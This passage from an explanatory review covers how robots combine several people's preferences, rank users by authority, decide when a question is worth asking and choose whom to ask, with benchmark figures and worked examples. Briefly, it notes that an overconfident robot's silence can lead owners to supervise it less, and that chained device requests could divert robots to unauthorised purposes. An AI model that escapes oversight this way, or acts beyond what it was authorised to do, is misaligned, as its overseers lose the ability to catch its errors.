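Kleine Buening and colleagues study a setting without such costs. People compare pairs of recorded attempts, a program fits a reward function to each person's comparisons, and the robot looks for the behaviour with the highest average reward. A method is strategyproof if each person gets at least as much reward on average from labelling honestly as from labelling dishonestly, whatever the others report.

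When a robot maximises the sum of people's rewards, one person who lies can greatly reduce the total they actually get. Suppose four people each value a cooked dinner at 2.5, and a fifth doesn't want dinner but gets 0.1 from having his books sorted. The robot hums while it sorts books, which nobody likes or dislikes. The fifth person claims to value the humming at 11, so the robot sorts his books and the household gets 0.1 instead of 10. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that lies like this can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. Maximising the reward of the worst-off person isn't strategyproof either, since people can pretend to be worse off than they are.

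They also prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for k people may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total, even with unlimited data. Suppose the robot always obeys the same person in a household of five. His favourite dinner is pizza, worth 10 to him and nothing to the others. Soup is worth 10 to each of the others and 9.9 to him. He has no reason to lie, but the household gets 10 points instead of 49.9.

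To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues use a median, the middle value when the reports are in order:

1. Estimate how much weight each person gives to every feature, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across people.
3. Choose the behaviour by pessimistic planning within those margins.

Suppose five people rate vacuuming at night at +1, +1, +1, −10 and −10. The median is +1, so the robot vacuums at night. An opponent who reports −1,000 instead of −10 doesn't change the median, and supporters are already getting what they want. If the robot knew everyone's reported weights exactly, nobody could gain by lying. Because it has to estimate those weights from comparisons, a small incentive to lie remains. The upper limit on that incentive halves when each person answers four times as many comparisons.

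The example also shows the price. The true total for vacuuming at night is −17, and a robot that added up honest reports would leave the vacuum cleaner off. A median doesn't register how strongly the minority feels. The loss in average reward is at most of the order of

√(d/k) + k√(d/n),

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per person. More comparisons shrink only the second term. The first shrinks as more people take part, which helps a company with thousands of users but not a family of five. It also depends on the median approaching the average in a large group, which it does if strong feelings are balanced on both sides. If 60% of a city rated night vacuuming at +1 and 40% at −10, the median would stay at +1 and the average at −3.4, however many people answered.

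The proof also assumes that the robot can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Ana and Ben's case doesn't meet this assumption, because more time in the kitchen means less in the garden. With only two people there is no middle report either, and averaging the two would let Ana exaggerate again.

### Ranking people instead

Instead of combining preferences, the robot could rank people and follow the highest-ranked person whenever requests conflict. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out, because one person decides. The person at the top has no reason to exaggerate, and people lower down can't win a conflict by exaggerating, though they might claim a rank they don't have. If Ana ranked above Ben, the robot would spend the whole hour in the kitchen, the same result she got by lying.

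In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can follow such a ranking. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, simulates office assistants, not robots. In 1,298 scenarios, 2 to 10 users with stated authority levels send requests at the same time, some of which conflict. One user might ask for a report of under 100 words and another for more than 500. The model must satisfy every compatible request and follow the user with more authority when requests conflict. A program checks what share of the requirements the answer meets. In another 304 scenarios, the model only has to choose which requests to accept. Its score on this task, out of 100, falls when it accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept.

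These are the results for four of the 26 models tested:

| Model | Score for choosing requests | Requirements met | Met when requests agree | Met when requests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2% | 94.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3% | 94.2% | 86.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 69.5 | 85.7% | 92.4% | 82.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.1 | 70.2% | 86% | 62% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest on requirements met, at 93.4%, and the much older and smaller Llama 3 8B scored lowest, at 29.8%. Conflict lowered accuracy for nearly every model. GPT-5.6 Sol was better than GLM-5.3 at choosing which requests to follow but worse at carrying them out, so choosing well didn't guarantee a correct answer.

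A simple remedy is to remove lower-ranked users' requests before the model sees them. When Yang and colleagues tried this, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose by 15 points and Qwen3-30B's fell by 5, although the drop was within the margin of error. They suggest that the removed requests may have contained useful context. For instance, Ben might have no say over the kitchen but be the only person in the household to mention that the tap is leaking.

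Models may also rank people differently from how they are told to. Yang and colleagues gave the most authority to the person with the most junior job title and told the models that authority depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models they tested did as well as before, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 7 points lower. A robot with the same problem might follow a father's instructions about dinner even though the family had put his daughter in charge of it.

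When everyone ranked equally and the model had to find a meeting time that suited all required participants, the best model succeeded in 80% of cases. This doesn't show that compromise is harder than obedience, because scheduling also involves several rounds of conversation. But when a single organiser spoke for everyone under the same constraints, success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points for the four models tested, which suggests that keeping track of several people is difficult in itself.

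### People whom the ranking leaves out

Someone must also decide who belongs in the ranking. In *From Grind to Grasp*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Sunehag (2026) argues that robots and other devices should work within arrangements their users have approved and check with those users before changing roles. Otherwise, requests passed from device to device could gradually divert them to purposes that nobody authorised. Sunehag has the same concern about instructions from people a device isn't assigned to follow, and about intentions it infers from their gaze or behaviour. Under this proposal, if a neighbour asked Ana and Ben's robot to weed his garden every Friday, it would check with them first. Sunehag supports the proposal by argument and doesn't test it on robots.

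The objection to ranking people by their authority over a robot is that this can silence the person with the most at stake, because a robot also affects people who have no authority over it. In a care home, the staff may be its assigned users while the residents live with what it does. If the robot heeds only the staff, it may keep entering a resident's room on its early round while she is dressing, although she has asked it not to. Referring her request to the staff helps if somebody is available and sympathetic, but the staff may benefit from the early round.

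Yang and colleagues say that authority should come from an explicit, inspectable policy based on ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. They don't recommend using their benchmark's hierarchy in practice, and they warn that ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce existing inequalities of power.

A fuller reply separates the right to direct a robot from the right to have it consider your interests. The resident can't send the robot to clean the corridor, but her discomfort can still count in W. Suppose the early round adds 2 points for the staff and subtracts 6 for her. The robot enters if W includes only the staff, but waits if W also includes her. However, counting her reported discomfort gives her the same opportunity to exaggerate that Ana had. A fixed rule, such as never entering while somebody is dressing, doesn't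 depend on how strongly anyone claims to feel, but it protects only the interests its designers thought of.

Writing such a rule into a robot's instructions may not be enough. In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) gave ten models used in robotics a choice of actions in 8,707 computer-generated household scenes. The actions served different values, which the researchers identified from simulated reactions of the people affected. By default, the models tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines over privacy. When the instructions prioritised a value that conflicted with a model's usual preference, the models chose the wrong action about 80% of the time on average. The test didn't involve ranking people, but it suggests that a rule protecting the resident's privacy needs a check outside the model, such as navigation software that keeps the robot out of her room until she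 has opened the door.

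## When is a question worth its cost?

Many of the remedies so far involve the robot asking someone a question. It might ask why a person pushed its arm, test a visitor with a check question, or ask a trusted person to choose between candidate reward functions. Every question interrupts someone, and a robot that asked about every mug would be of little use, so the robot needs a rule for when to ask.

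### What an answer is worth

The value of information, introduced with the mug on the counter, has a simple formula:

VOI = Σ P(answer) × (best expected reward after that answer) − (best expected reward now).

The robot assigns a probability of 0.7 to the dishwasher being the right place. The right place earns +10 and the wrong one −10, so the expected reward for acting without asking is 4. Suppose the robot can ask somebody who is right nine times in ten.

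| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Probability that it is right | Expected reward from following it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dishwasher" | 0.66 | 0.955 | 9.1 |
| "Cupboard" | 0.34 | 0.794 | 5.9 |

The two rewards average 8 when weighted by the chance of hearing each answer. The answer is therefore worth 8 − 4 = 4, and the robot should ask if the penalty for interrupting is less than that.

An answer from a person who is right 70% of the time is worth nothing, because only a more accurate person can change the robot's plan. When the person's accuracy q is above 0.7, the answer is worth 20q − 14, which is 2 at 80% accuracy and 6 at 100%.

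Two answers can be valuable together even if each is worthless alone. Suppose the robot asks two independent people who are each right 70% of the time. If both say "cupboard", which happens 21% of the time, the probability that "cupboard" is correct rises to 0.7, and switching improves the expected reward from −4 to +4. The pair of answers is therefore worth 0.21 × 8 = 1.68. A robot that evaluates questions one at a time will never ask the first person, so it misses this benefit.

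An answer is also worth more the more often the robot can use it. If the same preference applies to the next 50 mugs and the robot has no other way to learn it, the 90%-accurate answer is worth 200 instead of 4. A robot should therefore ask about lasting preferences early.

To calculate whether to ask, a robot needs a sound belief and must know how accurate the person is, what is at stake and how disruptive the interruption would be. A robot seldom has all of this information, and each rule that roboticists use is designed to work without some of it.

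### Asking for the most information

One family of rules ignores the stakes and picks the question that should teach the robot most about the reward function θ. The expected information gain is

I = H(θ) − average of H(θ | answer),

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. For a belief with probabilities p, H = −Σ p log₂ p. The robot's belief about the mug has an entropy of 0.88 bits. An answer from the 90%-accurate person removes 0.46 bits on average. An answer from the 70%-accurate person removes 0.10 bits, even though it is worth nothing to the robot's decision.

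A robot that maximises information can also ask the wrong question. Suppose it considers the upper and lower racks equally likely to be right for a glass, and the choice earns only +1 if right and −1 if wrong. A perfect answer about the rack supplies 1 bit and is worth 1 point, while a perfect answer about the mug supplies 0.88 bits and is worth 6 points. The robot asks about the rack. This matters less in a training session, when nobody knows which decisions the robot will face later, so information is a reasonable substitute for value.

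### Asking when a threshold is crossed

Instead of relying on a person to watch and take over, as HG-DAgger does, a later method called ThriftyDAgger lets the robot request a takeover itself when

novelty(s) > a or risk(s) > b.

The robot measures a situation's novelty by how much several separately trained copies of its policy disagree about the next action. Risk is the estimated chance that the robot will fail from that situation. The designers set the thresholds for novelty and risk based on how often the robot may interrupt a person. If it may do so in 5% of situations, for example, they can set a threshold that 5% of recent situations exceed.

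A fixed threshold on uncertainty works well if the stakes and the quality of the answers stay the same. If p is the probability of the likelier place for the mug, a perfect answer is worth 20(1 − p). If an interruption counts as a loss of 2, the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.9. But handing somebody a hot pan, as in the earlier example, counts as a loss of 1,000. If the robot is fairly sure that the pan is cool, and p is now the probability that it is, a perfect answer is worth 1,000(1 − p), so the robot should ask whenever p is below 0.998. A single threshold will therefore produce either too few questions about pans or far too many about mugs.

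### KnowNo: asking when several options remain

When a robot plans with a language model, the model's stated confidence may bear little relation to how often it is right. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with KnowNo, a method based on conformal prediction. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that uses a model's scores to build a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability.

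The language model proposes up to four next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option y a confidence f(y). Beforehand, people label the right option in N example scenes. KnowNo records the score 1 − f(right option) for each scene and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. If ε is the acceptable share of failures, it takes the score at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, and calls it q̂. In a new scene, the robot forms the set

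C = {options y with f(y) ≥ 1 − q̂}.

If C holds one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose there are 19 labelled scenes and ε is 0.1, so q̂ is the 18th-lowest score. If that score is 0.8, every option with a confidence of at least 0.2 enters the set. If the robot's confidence is 0.65 for the dishwasher and 0.25 for the cupboard, both options enter the set and the robot asks. If its confidence is 0.85 for the dishwasher and 0.10 for the cupboard, only the dishwasher enters and the robot acts without asking.

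The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new scene comes from the same source as the 19 labelled ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The set misses the right option only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which happens 10% of the time. The guarantee doesn't depend on how good the model is, but a poor model gets a low threshold and large sets, so the robot asks more.

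That 10% is an average over all the sets of labelled scenes that people might have collected. An owner has only one set, which may be unrepresentative, so Ren and colleagues aim higher than the level they need. With 400 scenes, they have to set KnowNo's target at about 89% to be 99% certain of reaching at least 85%. Labelling that many scenes took them about 1.5 hours for one-step tasks and 4 hours for longer ones.

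Longer tasks also need a stricter score. If each of ten steps had an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole plan would have only about a 60% chance. KnowNo scores each example plan by the lowest confidence assigned to any of its correct steps, which makes the guarantee cover the entire plan.

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with "Simple Set", which adds options in order of confidence until their total passes a limit. They tuned the limit so that both methods planned equally well in simulation, then tested them on real robots.

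| Task | Method | Correct plans | Tasks completed | How often the robot asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food, target 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| | Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| | No questions | 41% | 38% | – |
| Office kitchen, target 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| | Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| | No questions | 62% | 51% | – |

KnowNo met its targets for correct plans with fewer questions, but it still needed help at least once in 92% of trials in the food task. Help rates would probably be lower with current language models than with the 2023 models it used. In the kitchen, the robot completed less than the target of 85% of tasks because the guarantee assumes that it can execute whatever it plans. The guarantee also assumes that the text given to the model describes the relevant objects and that people always choose correctly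 when asked.

### What a 90% guarantee leaves out

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that KnowNo's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over all scenes. If 5% of a robot's tasks involve medicines and it gets all of them wrong, it can still meet a 90% target by getting 94.8% of the other tasks right.

No method can fully repair this. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) cites a proof that, with finitely many examples, a guarantee for each individual situation is impossible unless the set contains every answer. As a compromise, it proposes dividing situations into groups and calibrating each group separately. The robot could then use a separate threshold for medicines, but by KnowNo's formula each group would need at least nine labelled scenes for a 90% guarantee and at least 99 for a 99% guarantee.

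Another line of work tries to reduce the number of questions. Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025), in *CoFineLLM*, train the language model with its later use in mind. They add a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

penalty = max(0, p_rival − δ), if p_right ≥ δ, and 0 otherwise.

Here δ is the conformal threshold, p_right is the confidence in the right action and p_rival is the highest confidence in a wrong one. If δ is 0.2, p_right is 0.7 and p_rival is 0.25, the penalty is 0.05. Training pushes p_rival below the threshold so that the robot no longer has to ask. If the right action isn't in the set, the penalty is zero and training focuses on getting the answer right. The program recalculates δ regularly as the model changes.

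Wang and colleagues tested a small model, Gemma3-1B, on 400 simulated missions such as putting a ball next to a key. With a target of 95%, the model needed help at 12.7% of steps after ordinary fine-tuning and 9.7% after CoFineLLM. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41% to 50%. Most of the reduction in help came from ordinary fine-tuning, because the original model needed help at every step.

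Both trained models produced correct plans in 98.7% of missions, well above the target. When Wang and colleagues lowered the target to 85%, CoFineLLM still produced correct plans in 97% and asked for help at only 1% of steps. The target can therefore be a poor guide to how many questions a robot needs, although an owner who chooses the lower target has no guarantee of exceeding it. The program, rather than a person, supplied all the help in these tests.

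### Learning from past requests

Each rule so far assumes that help, once given, is good. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, instead train a robot on records of what happened after people stepped in. Their robot explores tunnels and other difficult terrain while a remote operator can guide it by placing waypoints on a map. At every step it either carries on or asks, and it learns the long-run value Q of each choice from

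Q(z, a) ≈ r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿ max Q(z′, a′),

where z summarises recent observations, r is the reward at each step, γ discounts later rewards and z′ is the summary n steps on. The robot asks when Q is higher for asking.

The robot earns +1 for a step that explores new ground and −1 for one that doesn't. If it asks and the operator's help leads to progress, it earns

1 + 10/(1 + exp(−extra area explored)).

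The robot loses 1 point when help achieves nothing. If nobody responds, it loses a point if it moves on by itself and gains one if it stays stuck, since the request was justified. Even slight progress after help earns about 6 points, six times the reward for a step of independent progress, and the formula deducts nothing for the operator's time. The policy could therefore have learned to ask constantly, but in tests it asked less often than a fixed rule did.

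Jiang and colleagues trained the policy on 134 simulated missions, using a model of novice and expert operators based on 27 real people. Twenty people then supervised a four-legged Spot robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions while checking the robot's identification of objects in photographs. The fixed rule raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 cm in 12 seconds or explored nothing new for 10 seconds.

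| | No alerts | Fixed thresholds | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

People did more with fewer interruptions, and these differences were statistically significant. However, they did not trust the robot significantly more or find its alerts more useful.

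In simulation, Jiang and colleagues also measured the value of information almost directly, by replaying 40 situations with and without human help. Help increased the area explored by 7.7 m² on average. With the learned policy, the robot asked for help mainly when it predicted little progress alone, and more often when it also predicted that help would work. The policy's main weakness is that it needs a record of many past interventions in similar work, which a new household robot won't have.

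### Choosing the question and its format

Once a robot has decided to ask, it can request a demonstration, a correction, a comparison or a simple yes or no. INQUIRE, a method from 2022, scores possible questions in several formats by their expected information gain and their cost. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) also considers the chance that the person will answer.

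Their robot knows its task but not which side effects people mind, such as broken vases. It groups similar situations and asks more often about groups where people's answers have contradicted its predictions. It then picks the format f with the highest value of

ψ(f) / (V(f) × C(f)) + √(log t / n(f)).

Here ψ is the probability of an answer, C is the effort of answering, t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the robot has received that format. V is the gap remaining between the robot's predictions and the person's answers after the robot last learned from that format, so a low V is good. The square root favours formats that the robot has rarely tried.

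Suppose people answer 90% of yes-or-no questions, and each answer takes an effort of 1 and leaves a gap of 0.3. They give only half of the requested demonstrations, and each takes an effort of 3 but leaves a gap of 0.05. The first part of the formula gives 3.0 for yes-or-no questions and 3.3 for demonstrations, so the robot would request a demonstration unless it had already received many more demonstrations than answers.

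In the journal version, *Adaptive querying for reward learning from human feedback* (2026), 30 people taught a robot arm to carry a soft toy and a rigid box past fragile objects. The average penalty for collisions was 3.8 with the adaptive method, 10.5 when the robot requested only demonstrations, and 11.6 when it chose the format adaptively but picked situations at random. Choosing which situations to ask about mattered at least as much as choosing the format. An earlier method that selects formats by how rationally a person answers in each one had an average penalty of 5.0. The difference between this method and the adaptive one was about one standard error, so the study doesn't establish which is better.

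People rated demonstrations as more work (2.6 on a seven-point scale) than yes-or-no approval (2.1). They did not rate the adaptive method as significantly less work than any of the alternatives. The method also assumes that people always answer immediately and accurately, and so far it works only where designers can divide the world into separate states, such as squares on a table.

### Telling the teacher what is unclear

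A robot can also say what it is unsure about. Suppose a man shows one several times how to carry coffee past a laptop. He always keeps the cup upright, but his distance from the laptop varies between 10 and 60 cm. He may not care about the laptop, or he may have been concentrating on the cup.

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature its own rationality parameter, so that a path τ has a probability proportional to

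exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ is the feature, θᵢ its importance and βᵢ the attention the person pays to it. If βᵢ is zero, the value of θᵢ makes no difference to what the person does, so the demonstrations cannot reveal it. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if somebody were controlling them, using simulated demonstrations as a standard. A language model helps to exclude irrelevant ones, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations.

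This only works for features the robot already has. In the earlier coffee example, the robot had no feature for distance from people, so it could not have named what it was missing.

Twelve people taught a real robot arm under three conditions: the robot asked for demonstrations without comment, first showed the path it had learned, or named the feature it was unsure of. When the robot named the feature, the new demonstrations raised the reward of the learned behaviour by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the other two conditions, they lowered it by 0.018 and 0.016. The gain is small, and the setup was favourable, since the robot always named the right feature and people knew all four goals in advance.

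### Overconfident robots

An overconfident robot will undervalue questions. Suppose it gives the dishwasher a probability of 0.95 in households where the true figure is 0.7. It calculates that the answer "cupboard", if 90% accurate, would only lower that probability to 0.68. No answer could change its plan, so it values the question at zero, when the question is actually worth 4.

Conformal calibration prevents this as long as new scenes resemble the labelled ones, but the robot asks more questions when its model is worse. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, which favoured the options lettered D and E regardless of content, the robot still reached its planning target, but it would have asked in 86% of trials instead of 67%. Wang and colleagues' untrained model gave wrong actions such high probabilities that every prediction set contained all six possible actions,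 so asking a person to choose from the set would leave them to do the planning.

### Questions that people can't answer

A robot may also ask a question because it cannot predict the answer, when the person can't either. Information gain allows for this if we write it the other way round:

I = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ).

The second part is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's reward function. Suppose the robot has no idea which of two attempts is better, and asks somebody with β = 0.2 to compare them. If their rewards differ by 0.5, the person picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. The answer has the maximum entropy of 1 bit, but it gives the robot only 0.002 bits of information about which attempt is better. A robot that always asks the question whose answer it is least sure of will choose many like this.

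The correction depends on how well the robot estimates people's accuracy. A robot that overestimates the accuracy of the person it asks can do worse than if it had never asked. KnowNo has the same weakness. If a robot asks in 67% of trials and people choose wrongly in a tenth of those, its success rate could fall by almost 7 percentage points.

Whether a question is worth asking also depends on why the robot is uncertain. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* mentions work from 2024 that separates ambiguity from difficulty. A person who says "put the bowl in the microwave" can easily tell the robot which of two bowls they meant, but may not know whether a stack of plates will hold. The learned policy of Jiang and colleagues handles the second case best, because it can learn to stop asking where help has rarely worked. A robot may also get a better answer from somebody else, or at a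 quieter moment.

### What a question gives away

People also draw conclusions from what a robot asks. In Merker and colleagues' study, participants who heard about the laptop concentrated on it and controlled the other features less carefully, as if the robot had already mastered them. A robot that doesn't account for this may infer from their demonstrations that keeping the cup upright no longer matters.

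Merker and colleagues avoid this by giving the new demonstrations a high β for the named feature and a low β for the rest, and doing the reverse for the original ones. This adjustment accounted for most of the measured benefit. When the robot treated all demonstrations alike, naming the feature changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as asking without comment. When they applied the adjustment in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The question helped mainly because the robot could use it to infer what people would be paying attention to.

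Silence can mislead people in the same way. If a robot usually asks when it is unsure, its owner may reasonably assume that it understands everything it doesn't ask about, and check its work less. An overconfident robot would then get less supervision on the tasks it misunderstands, where it needs supervision.

Showing people the path the robot has learned gives them more information. Five of the 12 participants preferred this, and some said a visible flaw was easier to correct. Another five preferred to hear which feature was unclear. But people who only saw the path often misjudged which feature the robot had got wrong. A robot could both show its path and name the unclear feature, but the study did not test this.

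## Which of the people nearby should the robot ask?

CoBot-2, an office robot at Carnegie Mellon University, could find its way around a building but had no arms. To change floors, it drove to the lift, asked whoever was there to press the button and hold the door, and asked for the right floor once inside. *Symbiotic-Autonomous Service Robots for User-Requested Tasks in a Multi-Floor Building*, by Veloso, Biswas and colleagues, describes a two-week trial in which the robot worked for two hours every weekday and completed 140 tasks, such as carrying objects and delivering messages. It waited 62 minutes for help with the lift and another 78 minutes for the people it was serving, for example to load an object. Its total waiting time averaged one minute per task.

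Wrong answers did little harm. If somebody told CoBot-2 to get out on the wrong floor, it detected the mistake from a marker outside the lift and asked for help to get back in. Sometimes nobody came to help, which was a bigger problem, and after five minutes the robot emailed its research team. A robot that chooses whom to ask therefore has to consider where people are and whether they will respond, as well as how often they are right.

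### Helpers with a place on the map

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, add such people to a POMDP. In their human observation provider POMDP, or HOP-POMDP, a robot that is unsure where it is can ask people in nearby offices. They tell it where it is, but not what to do next. Each person has four properties:

- Location: the person can help only when the robot is in a particular state s, such as outside their door.
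- Availability, α: the probability that they answer at all.
- Accuracy, η: the probability that an answer is correct, if they give one.
- Cost, λ: the penalty for asking, which the robot pays only if they answer.

When the robot asks, it gets the right answer with probability αη, a wrong answer with probability α(1 − η), and no answer with probability 1 − α.

The same model works for the mug. An answer from a 90%-accurate person was worth 4 points. If that person is a resident who is in her room half the time, going to her door is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 points, before the robot subtracts points for the trip and the interruption. The robot loses no points reaching a visitor standing beside it, but he is only 70% accurate, so his answer alone is worth 0 points.

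The visitor can still be useful if the robot plans further ahead. Suppose the trip to the resident subtracts 1.5 from the plan's value whether or not she is in, leaving a net value of 0.5. If the robot asks the visitor first and he says "dishwasher", its probability for the dishwasher rises from 0.70 to 0.84. Going to the resident is then worth only 0.55, less than the 1.5 subtracted for the trip, so the robot stays where it is. If he says "cupboard", which happens 42% of the time, the probability falls to 0.5 and going to her is worth 4. Asking him first raises the net value of the plan to 0.42 × (4 − 1.5) = 1.05, because the robot then makes the trip only when it is worthwhile.

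A robot can average out a sensor's noise by reading it repeatedly, but Rosenthal and colleagues expect that a person asked the same question again will probably give the same answer. So if nobody responds, their robot takes the best action that doesn't involve asking. They also assume that an unanswered request bothers nobody, which encourages the robot to try people who are rarely available. That seems optimistic, since somebody who hears a robot at the door and ignores it has still been interrupted.

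### Learning who answers and who is right

The robot rarely knows α and η when it starts work. Rosenthal and colleagues' learning algorithm, LM-HOP, estimates them while the robot does its job. If t counts the runs so far and b is the robot's belief that it is at a particular person's door, an answer changes that person's estimated availability to

(1 − b/t)α + b/t,

and silence changes it to (1 − b/t)α.

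Suppose that on its tenth run the robot is 80% sure it is outside Ana's office and 20% sure it is outside Ben's, and it estimates each person's availability at 0.6. If nobody answers, Ana's estimate drops to 0.55 and Ben's to 0.59. If the robot was actually outside Ben's office, Ana's estimate has fallen more even though Ben was the one who was absent. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the estimates may never reach the true values. Accuracy estimates have a similar problem, because the robot judges an answer by whether it agrees with where the robot thinks it is. A robot that is confident but wrong about its location will lower its rating of a helper who is right.

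They tested the algorithm on a small artificial problem with two helpers, whose true availabilities were 0.7 and 0.4. After 5,000 runs, the estimates were 0.67 and 0.41. The robot made a new plan only when its records differed significantly from its current estimates, which happened 20 to 30 times. Earlier methods for problems of similar size needed between a thousand and a million new plans.

LM-HOP's rewards were less impressive. It earned an average of 3.0 per run, compared with −0.2 for a robot that only explored, 4.7 for one that always followed its current best plan, and 5.6 for one that knew the true values from the start. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP to always following the current best plan, because the rewards from that strategy depended heavily on which path the robot happened to try first.

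They also planned a route through part of their building, using availability data from a study of 78 offices. The HOP-POMDP chose a longer route over the shortest one because it passed more people who were likely to be in their offices. They did not report how often a real robot succeeded on either route.

### Waiting at the lift or fetching someone

Some help has to be given in a particular place. If nobody is at the lift, CoBot can wait there or fetch someone from an office. Rosenthal and Veloso (2012), in *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, asked 50 people what the robot should do. Most wanted it to try the lift first, and 80% said they would be more willing to leave their office if it had already done so. People also disliked making an unnecessary trip. If they reached the lift and found nobody else there, 69% would help again within eight hours, but only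 47% would if somebody else had turned up in the meantime.

With the resulting planner, the robot first waits at the lift. Its time limit comes from the ski-rental problem, in which a skier who doesn't know how long the season will last must decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair. A simple rule is to rent until the rent paid equals the purchase price. Likewise, if fetching someone takes three minutes on average, the robot waits up to three minutes before going to the offices. It can expect to spend at most six minutes, twice as long as if it had gone there immediately.

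The planner then compares offices. If we leave out the chance that the helper can't do the task or turns out to be unnecessary, the expected cost of trying an office is

travel + α × asking + αw × return + (1 − αw) × F,

where w is the probability that a person who is in agrees to help, "return" is the cost of their walk to the lift, and F is a large fixed cost for finding no help.

Suppose the penalty for asking is 1 and F is 20. The nearest office is 1 unit away, and its occupant is in 40% of the time and agrees half the time. The expected penalty for trying her is 1 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 16 = 17.6. Another person is 3 units away but is in 90% of the time and agrees 80% of the time. The expected penalty for trying him is lower, at 3 + 0.9 + 2.2 + 5.6 = 11.7, so the robot should skip the nearest office. The full formula would also include what the robot should do after each refusal, but that takes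 too long to compute with many offices.

In a simulation with 28 offices, a robot that only waited took about 5 minutes to find help on the busier floor and 10 on the quieter one. A robot that always went straight to the offices usually took less than 3 minutes. The planner's times fell between the two, and it visited half as many offices as the second robot on the busier floor and 20% fewer on the quieter one.

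When the real CoBot only waited at the lift, it found help after an average of one minute over 66 trips, much faster than the simulation had predicted. Rosenthal and Veloso attribute this to people following the new robot around. Once the novelty had worn off, they tried the planner, and CoBot waited an average of 190 seconds before leaving the lift. That figure excludes the search for a helper, so it doesn't show the total time the robot went without help.

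### Being in is not the same as being willing

The HOP-POMDP counts a person who is out and a person who ignores the robot in the same way. Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning*, separate a person's general helpfulness from their situation. In their model, the probability that someone helps is

1 / (1 + exp(−f)), with f = h + c₁ + c₂b + c₃bρ.

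Here h is the person's helpfulness, b is how busy they are (0 means no deadline and 1 means no time to spare), and ρ is the share of the last five encounters in which the robot asked them for help.

They fitted the model to an online study in which 140 people did computer maintenance in a virtual office while a lost robot asked them to lead it to a room. People led it to the right room 29% of the time and ignored it 45% of the time. The fitted values of c₁, c₂ and c₃ were −0.05, −5.90 and −8.60, which give these probabilities of helping:

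| Situation | Average person | Unusually helpful person |
|---|---|---|
| Free time | 49% | 92% |
| Fairly busy, robot seldom asks | 24% | 78% |
| Fairly busy, robot always asks | 11% | 58% |
| Very busy, robot seldom asks | 7% | 46% |
| Very busy, robot always asks | 1% | 8% |

"Unusually helpful" means one standard deviation above average, "seldom" means in one encounter out of five, and b is 1/7 for fairly busy people and 1/3 for very busy people. In this model, frequent requests put people off only when they are busy.

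The robot can't observe h, so it keeps a belief about each person and sometimes asks a stranger partly to find out how helpful they are. In a second online study, two groups of 50 people each tried a robot with the full model and a robot with a simpler one. Each robot met its participant 20 times, earned 1 point for reaching the right room and lost 0.2 points for each request.

| What the robot's model includes | Requests | Helped | Not helped | Reward |
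|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and situation | 7.8 | 3.8 | 3.9 | 2.74 |
| Situation only | 9.6 | 3.3 | 6.4 | 1.87 |
| Helpfulness only | 10.4 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 1.80 |

With the full model, the robot asked less often and earned significantly more. Most of the improvement came from avoiding requests that people would have refused. However, the virtual robot met only one person at a time and knew exactly how busy everyone was. A real robot would have to guess that from signs such as walking speed or a calendar.

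A robot that learns who is helpful will keep asking the same people. Nanavati and colleagues warn that this could especially burden women, since research has found that women tend to be more helpful or that others expect them to be. They suggest penalising the robot for asking the same person repeatedly. In the mug example, a penalty that rises by 1 with each request to the resident would cancel out the value of her answer after a few questions, and the robot would then have to ask someone else or decide for itself.

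### The hidden utility bandit

A robot with several possible teachers also has to decide how much of its time to spend on questions. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, which they have since revised, formalise this as a hidden utility bandit, or HUB. It consists of:

- a set of items, such as types of research paper;
- a utility function U, which gives the value of each item and which the learner can't see;
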